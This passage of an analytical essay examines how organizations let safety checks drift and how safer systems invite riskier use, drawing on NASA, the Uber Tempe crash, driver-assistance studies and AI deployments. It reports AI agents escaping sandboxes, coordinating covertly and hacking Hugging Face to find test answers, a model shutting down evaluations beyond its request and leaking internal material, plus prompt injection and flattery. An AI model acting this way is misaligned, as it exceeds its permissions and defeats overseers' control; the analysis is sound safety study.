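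Leveson, Allen and Storey described several gaps between procedure and practice in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*. When an aircraft entered the zone, one controller on the radar plane was supposed to hand it over to the zone's controller. Controllers didn't do this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border for a short time, so two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort. On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the zone's controller did not know they were there.

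A second, more experienced crew was on board to show the new controllers how things worked locally, but one member was on a break in the galley and another was napping. Nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported that a senior general thought it safe to assume that a separate coordination meeting for the air crews, scheduled for the day before the shootdown, had gone ahead "as a matter of routine".

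The commander of the whole operation had looked for himself and still got the wrong impression. He flew as a passenger on the helicopters and thought the radar plane was tracking them well. He saw the helicopters' schedules at briefings for F-16 pilots and assumed that every squadron received them, but the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 pilots who shot down the helicopters had never received the schedules.

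According to Snook, practical drift does little harm while groups work separately, because each group's shortcuts suit its own work. It becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on one another, since each expects the others to follow the written rules.

### Cost, effort and the boundary of safe work

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a more general explanation, which applies even without a warning sign or a broken rule. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs and try small variations. Workers tend to keep those that save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Both pressures move the work away from the limits of exhaustion and bankruptcy and toward a third limit, beyond which it is unsafe. Nobody can see exactly where this limit is, so an organization may find it only by having an accident.

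Several layers of protection make a lapse harder to notice, because removing one layer usually has no visible effect. Suppose two reviewers check every file in an office that handles 10,000 cases a month. Each reviewer catches 75% of the errors that reach them, and one in ten customers affected by a missed error complains. The table shows what happens if the second check lapses.

| Model's error rate | Escaped errors, two checks | Escaped errors, one check | Complaints per month |
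|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 100 | 2.5 → 10 |
| 1% | 6 | 25 | 0.6 → 2.5 |

In both cases, losing the second check quadruples the harm. With the worse model, this means seven or eight extra complaints a month, which might lead a manager to investigate, but with the better model it means only about two, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. A better model can therefore make the loss of a check harder to notice as well as more likely.

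Rasmussen expected people to use up extra safety margins, and gave anti-lock brakes as one example. He thought safety campaigns could counter cost pressure, but only while they lasted. He considered it most promising to show people where the limit lies and let them practice working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he described. The simulation shows that the theory is consistent, but not how often real organizations behave that way.

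The differences between the three explanations matter when an office tries to protect its checks. Vaughan's would fit an office whose reviewers notice that an AI model sometimes invents a policy number, decide that the payment system will reject any false number, and tolerate more and more of them. Snook's would fit if the reviewers stopped verifying addresses because they assumed the payments team did it, while the payments team assumed the reviewers did. Rasmussen's would fit if reviewers in a hurry found that four minutes per file seemed to work as well as five, and later that three did too. An audit of whether staff follow written procedures might uncover the unchecked addresses, but it would have found much less at NASA, where people had followed the procedures.

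### Why a clean record misleads

All three processes depend on people treating an absence of accidents as evidence of safety. It is evidence, but often weaker than it seems. If a system fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

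The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 79% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

After 300 runs without an error, the true failure rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 errors a month in an office that handles 10,000 cases a month. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. By the same calculation, a loss rate of more than one flight in ten was still possible.

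The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers open only one file in ten, they have checked only 30 of 300 cases with no known errors, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Managers who cite a clean record to justify checking even less may therefore be relying on evidence that their earlier cuts to checking have weakened.

A record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. The shuttle's earlier flights were weak evidence about a launch in colder weather than any before. If an office fully checks 3,000 claims and finds no errors, that is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and it may justify lighter review of similar claims. But the record may no longer apply if the developer updates the model or the office starts using it for a new kind of claim. The record still has some value if the change is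 small, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

Near misses can reveal a danger before it causes harm, yet people often count them as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission. Participants judged the same decisions more favorably if the mission had escaped failure by luck than if it had failed. In another experiment, people who knew about past near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not.

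In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose an AI model enters the wrong account number and the bank rejects the payment only because that account has closed. The finding suggests that staff would become less cautious if the office recorded the event as "no loss" and more cautious if it recorded it as "nearly paid a stranger".

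### Drift in AI deployments

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. He argued that companies were treating the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not always follow instructions. Attackers can also manipulate models through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads. Companies still let models take important actions, and because this usually goes well, they relax or drop human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

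The software developer Simon Willison (2025) shared this concern in a blog post with the same title as Rehberger's essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, where he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss. A clean record is especially poor evidence of safety from attackers, and the 3/n formula does not cover them, because they don't strike at random. They may wait until a system controls something worth stealing, then use the same trick against many companies at once.

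A weakness in Rehberger's comparison with NASA is that NASA had a written specification under which the O-rings should not have eroded, while many companies never had a rule about how closely to supervise an AI model. Some companies may also have reduced supervision after weighing the risk carefully. To show that deviance has become normal, a critic would need evidence that a company once considered a practice unsafe and changed its mind only because nothing had gone wrong.

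Similar drift could occur inside an AI company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The paper identifies over-reliance as one way that harm could happen without such scheming.

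In this scenario, teams start by using AI for low-risk work such as documentation and software testing. The model does well, so they give it more freedom and gradually supervise it less. It takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do, and eventually it writes most of the new software. By then the staff no longer understand the software well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions. Barrett and colleagues thought the danger was greatest in systems where an undetected error would have severe consequences, including the tools the company uses to test whether its models are safe.

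Over-reliance of this kind would be harder to reverse than a drop in effort. A company can tell reviewers to spend five minutes on a file again, but it can't quickly restore knowledge that its engineers have lost. The reviewers who developed the scenario called it "highly plausible" without strong oversight. But they relied on group discussion and analysis and didn't measure supervision at Google, so the scenario describes only what could happen there.

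OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 followed part of Vaughan's sequence. OpenAI described the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Before this one, some expert testers warned that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI chose the favorable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

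So far this resembles Vaughan's account of NASA. Experts sensed a problem, the data seemed reassuring, and the organization accepted the risk. OpenAI deliberately released the update, as NASA deliberately approved each launch, but it did not set out to stop relying on its testers' judgment. Unlike in Vaughan's account, the problem never became the new standard. Users noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. It then said it would block future releases over such problems even when the numbers looked good. The harm was public and appeared quickly, so OpenAI had little time to get used to it.

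### The problem of hindsight

Researchers usually identify drift after an accident, when they already know which departures from the rules to look for. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow instructions exactly, and often have good reasons not to. Investigators of any accident will therefore find that somebody broke a rule. If 90% of organizations take shortcuts, and shortcuts have no effect on accidents, about 90% of the organizations that have accidents will still have taken shortcuts. To find out whether shortcuts cause accidents, researchers also need to study organizations that took them and had no accident.

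Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board both recognized this problem. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because a person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, and NASA's staff did not see their choices that way.

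Hindsight is a less serious objection to the evidence from NASA than to that from Iraq. NASA's documents recorded its changing judgments before each accident, so investigators did not have to infer them from the outcome. In the Iraq case, Leveson and colleagues could say only that the practice of not handing over helicopters had "probably" developed over time. They also found that nobody had ever established a handover procedure for helicopters. If so, the controllers were partly improvising without instructions rather than drifting away from them. Leveson and colleagues questioned Snook's suggestion that a broken computer terminal had contributed by disrupting communication between the two controllers, because controllers normally did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

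Measuring drift before an accident would mean writing down which checks matter and how often people should do them, then recording what they actually do. The records would have to cover every team, since the commander in Iraq was misled by looking at a team that was unusually well informed. Software can collect some of this automatically; for example, a coding agent can log which actions its user approved. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also monitor near misses and define which events, such as a model update, require a new safety assessment. DeepMind had said its argument would hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but the reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not based on anything measurable.

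The choice of baseline also affects whether an office notices a gradual decline in its checking. Suppose an office plants known errors to measure its catch rate, which starts at 75% and falls by one percentage point a month. If it compares each month only with the last, it will probably never notice the decline, because detecting a one-point fall reliably would take about 30,000 planted errors in each month (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real change). After 15 months the catch rate will be 60%, and about 150 planted errors in each of the two periods would be enough to detect the difference from the original 75%. The office would need to keep the planted errors equally difficult throughout, and keep the original figure as its standard even after everyone has grown used to a lower one.

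## How safer models lead to wider and riskier use

An organization that doesn't reduce its checking can still lose the safety gain from a better model if it uses the model for more cases, or for cases where a mistake does more damage.

### More cases with fewer errors in each

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives an example in which companies use AI to develop products faster, so a review agency receives three times as many applications. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%. For instance, wrongly approving 2% of 1,000 applications lets through 20 harmful products, while wrongly approving 1% of 3,000 lets through 30.

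Whether this is risk compensation depends on why applications tripled, which the agency's totals don't show. If companies applied more often because screening had improved, an expected fall from 20 harmful approvals to 10 became a rise to 30, which is an offset of 200%. But in Naito's example, AI makes applications easier to produce, so they might have tripled under the old screening too. In that case, the old screening would have let through 60 harmful products, so better screening prevented 30 harmful approvals and the offset is zero.

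The extra approvals also have benefits. Naito argues that when errors cause severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of serious failures should determine what society tolerates. Used alone, that standard would count against a hospital that treated three times as many patients at half the death rate.

Higher volume can also weaken review even if no one cuts reviewers' hours. Suppose a model makes errors in 4% of the 10,000 files it handles each month, and reviewers have 1,000 hours to check them, or six minutes per file. If they catch 75% of the 400 errors, they miss 100. A new model makes errors in only 2% of files, so the office gives it 20,000 files a month. There are still 400 errors, but reviewers now have three minutes per file. If they catch only half the errors in that time, they miss 200.

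Naito cites research on patent examiners that supports this. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Applications can also increase faster than an office can hire examiners. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years.

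Naito's argument is theoretical and applies to institutions that anyone can send work to. By contrast, an insurer that decides how many claims to give its model can slow down when its reviewers fall behind, so any overload results from its decision not to.

### A developer who turns safety into capability

The economist Philip Trammell has modeled the same choice for a developer of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. S is the amount of safety work, and C is how capable the AI is or how widely the developer deploys it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. Other people do the safety work, and the developer then chooses C to maximize

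exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Greater capability makes survival more valuable but less likely. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0, so C = S − k

If S is below k, the developer builds nothing. Otherwise the chance of survival is exp(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises if k is positive. The table uses k = 1.

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C were always 1 |
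|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples C, although doubling it would have kept the risk unchanged. The developer adds capability until the proportional gain in value from another unit, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in the chance of survival, 1/S. Doubling S halves that loss, so C + k has to double from 2 to 4, and because k stays at 1, C rises from 1 to 3. The risk of catastrophe rises from 39% to 53%. At constant capability it would have fallen to 22%, so the added capability offsets about 178% of that reduction.

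This raises the developer's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.9, but it may leave other people worse off. For someone who gets the same benefit from AI but values life without it at 10 instead of 1, the expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 6.1.

The result depends on k. If the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If the developer considers life without AI even worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival.

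Whether safety work reduces overall risk also depends on how much there is to gain from taking more risk. Trammell compares AI with aviation. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers have little to gain from a recklessly flown plane. The model can represent this with a ceiling on C. With a ceiling of 3, the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47% as S rises from 2 to 4, but it returns to 61% at S = 6 and reaches 78% at S = 12.

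### Whether developers are holding back

This kind of compensation happens only if developers are already holding back for safety reasons. If they are building and selling as much as technology and money allow, safety work makes their products safer without leading them to build or sell more. Trammell largely accepted that AI developers were in this position at the time, but expected them to become more restrained as systems became more beneficial and more dangerous.

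The model also assumes that safety work makes a given system less dangerous, but much of this work measures how dangerous the system is. A test that reveals an unexpected danger gives a developer a reason to slow down. If several developers trust the same test, the most optimistic of them is also less likely to go ahead with something the others consider too risky.

Trammell thought compensation was usually incomplete in practice, partly because developers need time to respond. It also depends on the type of safety work. A method that protects only moderately capable systems gives a developer who knows its limits little reason to build more powerful systems.

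### Competition between developers

Rivals give a developer another reason to use safety gains for performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that can make an AI perform better by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets companies choose higher performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the model's interactive version, explains that competition can erase the breakthrough's entire benefit as companies take more risk to beat their rivals.

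This model has a limit similar to Trammell's ceiling. At some point, higher performance becomes too expensive, and companies can't use a safety improvement to go further. Small improvements may do nothing until companies reach this limit, after which each one reduces risk. Safety research is therefore most certain to help when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit.

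The two models differ on whether safety work can make matters worse. Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins the competition. Trammell gets the same result without competition, but still assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability. That assumption is doubtful for AI. A restriction that reliably stops today's model from deleting files may fail against a model that is better at getting around restrictions. Understanding this would give a developer less reason to expand, but a developer who didn't understand it could expand into serious danger.

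More recent theory also links safety to the decision to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The race can continue indefinitely if that risk is low but is ruled out if it is high. A safety improvement that lowered the risk could therefore restart a race that the firms had stopped out of fear. Firms also find it harder to agree on a slower pace if they can hide what their systems can do.

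A company's position in the race may also affect how safely it develops AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people developed less safely when they fell behind. In the experiment, pairs of participants competed under fixed rules, and the amount of risk each person bore privately varied. Government support can also have mixed effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper inputs can make AI more or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional computing power.

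### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview in an April 2026 *System Card* as the best-aligned model it had released, "by a significant margin", on essentially every dimension it could measure. Alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends. Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

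Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. These "increases in scope and capability can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

The company gave three reasons why the same could happen with a more capable model. Such a model can do more damage when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and it works well enough alone that users have an incentive to watch it less. Only the last reason involves risk compensation. The other two would increase risk even if people used the new model exactly as they had used the old one. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives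 the short answer that more capable models can do more harm if they fail.

Anthropic reported that one of its models reached unprecedented reliability and alignment, and that staff "accordingly" used it quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models. For example, staff might let a coding agent work longer between human approvals. The report is unusually direct evidence of risk compensation because Anthropic itself gave the improvement as the reason for the change. But the model was also much more capable than earlier ones, and staff may have given it more freedom mainly for that reason.

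Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent. These versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said the greater risk came from their capabilities and the new uses those made possible, not from worse alignment.

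Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". If wider and less supervised use had caused the whole increase, it would have offset more than 100% of the model's safety gains. But some of the increase came from the model's greater capabilities, and the overall rating doesn't separate the two causes.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

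In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking called ExploitGym. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by the research institute METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

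OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points mainly to how the tests were set up, rather than to the company trusting its models too much. OpenAI deliberately ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and it relied on sandboxes (isolated computer environments) to contain them. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages and had its own connection to the internet.

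OpenAI's sandbox setup was partly to blame. It gave many agents the same Artifactory password, which let them leave messages for one another without hacking anything. But to reach the internet, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, some previously unknown, so the setup can't explain the whole escape.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains stronger evidence of weak monitoring:

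| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
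| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 19 | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and said the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

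OpenAI also found problems in how it had trained the main model involved. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. They also rarely gave up on a task. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

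Showing risk compensation would require evidence that OpenAI relaxed its controls because its models had become safer. Complacency could explain the June 27 decision, but so could the staff's trust in the sandbox or their familiarity with strange behavior in hacking tests. A simpler explanation for the incident is that the models became more capable while the safeguards failed to keep up, which can increase harm even if nobody becomes less vigilant.

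Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. This suggests that the problem lay partly in how the industry tests powerful models, not only in how OpenAI judged its own.

### More caution after failures

Developers became more cautious after these incidents. OpenAI locked away the main model involved, delayed some of its largest training runs, tightened limits on internet access and used more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. Axios reported in late August that the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI also said it would slow capability growth when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic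 cited "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

This fits the earlier finding that people become more careful when they notice a failure, but they may not always do so when they need to. A break-in at another company is hard to ignore, while a few more wrongly rejected insurance claims each month may never alarm anyone.

Some of the added caution came before any failure. Anthropic held an early version of Mythos Preview back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour safety review because it expected the model to be so capable. It had never done this with a model before. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards partly because of Astra's capabilities. In both cases, a more capable model made its developer more cautious, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

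More checking did not guarantee better results, however. Anthropic's review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but the company later admitted it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it began using them. It had had difficulty reproducing, in automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems appeared.

Trammell's model has also become more relevant now that developers are visibly holding back for safety reasons. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability, and said it was developing the safeguards it would need to release future models more widely. When a developer holds a model back until it has better safeguards, improving the safeguards leads directly to wider use. The wider use may well be worth the risk, since Anthropic's partners were already using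 the model to help secure important software. But anyone who assumes the model will stay restricted will overestimate how much a new safeguard reduces risk.

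## Driver assistance and self-driving tests

A car with partial automation steers within its lane and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The driver does much the same job as someone reviewing an AI model's work, and researchers have filmed drivers doing it for weeks at a time. Companies must also respond to better automation. Developers testing self-driving cars decide how many people to put in each one, and manufacturers decide how strictly their cars check that drivers are paying attention.

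### Four weeks with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record how drivers change as they get used to partial automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist.

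According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the volunteers were at first about as likely to become disengaged (handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel) with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to become disengaged with Pilot Assist as at the start. Hagerty's *Acclimation to partial autonomy can be dangerous, study shows* quotes Reagan as saying they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed but not steering, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving.

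*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data on the first ten drivers and added 19 more. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the research, which created three groups. The first update kept the automatic steering working in places where it used to switch off, such as tunnels. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on distracting tasks done by hand, such as using a phone or eating.

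| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual driving | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual driving | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original software | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| B: better steering | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| C: better steering, stronger warnings | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS reported that all three groups of drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. However, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with it in the first two weeks and more distracted only in the last two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

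The first software update came close to a test of risk compensation, because group B had better automatic steering than group A. Group B was somewhat more distracted with Pilot Assist, but its drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel, whereas group A did so 6% of the time in the last two weeks. The data are too limited to settle the question, because group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total during those weeks, and its 25% distraction rate amounts to roughly nine minutes.

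Group C had the best software and was the most distracted, but its members also drove more than twice as much on highways, and their training emphasized the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software changes explained the differences in distraction. The study is therefore better evidence that people relax as they get used to partial automation than that they relax further when it improves.

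Drivers can also learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying attention. In another IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, Autopilot displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

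The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 escalated beyond the first reminder, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while that of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to silence a reminder by quickly nudging the wheel, and around the time of each alert they looked away from the road more often than before. A company that tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that attention was improving. An office could make the same mistake by counting how often reviewers click a button to confirm they have read a file.

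### Crashes with partial automation

Partial automation could still make driving safer overall if it prevented more crashes than distraction caused. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, looked for such a benefit in insurance claims. HLDI initially took early data to show that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. But its 2021 studies, which Cicchino (2024) summarizes in *Convenience or safety system?*, found no added benefit from partial automation.

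In the Nissan study, cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking and warnings had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no further reduction. The difference between 13% and 25% may not be due to cruise control, because the BMWs that had it also had a better version of emergency braking.

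Cicchino then used police reports from 17 states to study the crashes that partial automation should be best at preventing, on the highways where people mostly use it. On those highways, Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Nissans with emergency braking alone. But they also had 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference, such as the better headlights that cars with ProPILOT Assist generally had. BMW's system was not associated with significantly fewer crashes in which the car drifted out of its lane. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

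Distraction could have cancelled almost none of partial automation's safety benefit or almost all of it, because nobody knows how large the benefit would have been if drivers had stayed attentive. Emergency braking already prevents many of the crashes that partial automation is meant to prevent. Only 10% of American crashes in 2021 happened on interstate highways. If partial automation prevented a fifth of those and none elsewhere, total crashes would fall by only 2%, which a study of all insurance claims could easily miss. The crash data also show which cars had the system, but not whether drivers were using it when they crashed.

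According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system had contributed to two fatal crashes. But crash investigations cannot count the crashes that the system prevented.

### Uber's tests before the Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

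The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. When it determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about a second before impact and too late to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

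By then, Uber was running its tests with several safeguards missing or weak:

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | Uber's explanation | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and their braking commands could conflict | Stayed on |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Suppressed if it could not prevent the collision | To reduce false alarms and let the operator take over | Allowed even if it could only soften the impact |
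| Second operator | Removed in September–October 2017 | A tablet had simplified the work, and the company could run more cars | Restored |
| Camera facing the operator | Managers rarely watched the video | None reported | Automatic alarm and a report to the supervisor when the operator looked away |

Volvo simulated how its braking system would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, got similar results with a dummy on a test track. Uber's concern about interference was real, but its engineers solved the problem after the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority.

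When Uber used two operators, the one in the driver's seat watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Uber also lost a second person who might notice a hazard. That person's presence had reminded the driver to stay alert, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch a television show.

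Uber could have discovered the phone use from its cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked videos found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But they usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so many more operators may have broken the rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had a clean disciplinary record, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

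The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which drugs may have influenced.

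The Tempe crash is only a partial example of risk compensation. Uber cut the crew after replacing the second operator's laptop with a simpler tablet, and the NTSB does not report that the company did so because the software had become a safer driver. The savings on each car also let Uber test more cars. The new arrangement may have made sense for recording events, but it protected pedestrians poorly. With Volvo's braking off and Uber's own emergency braking limited, a second person watching the road mattered more than in a car that could brake for itself.

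Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It had also set up a separate safety department. These changes cost more than it would have cost to watch more of the video Uber was already recording.

### Tesla and texting at the wheel

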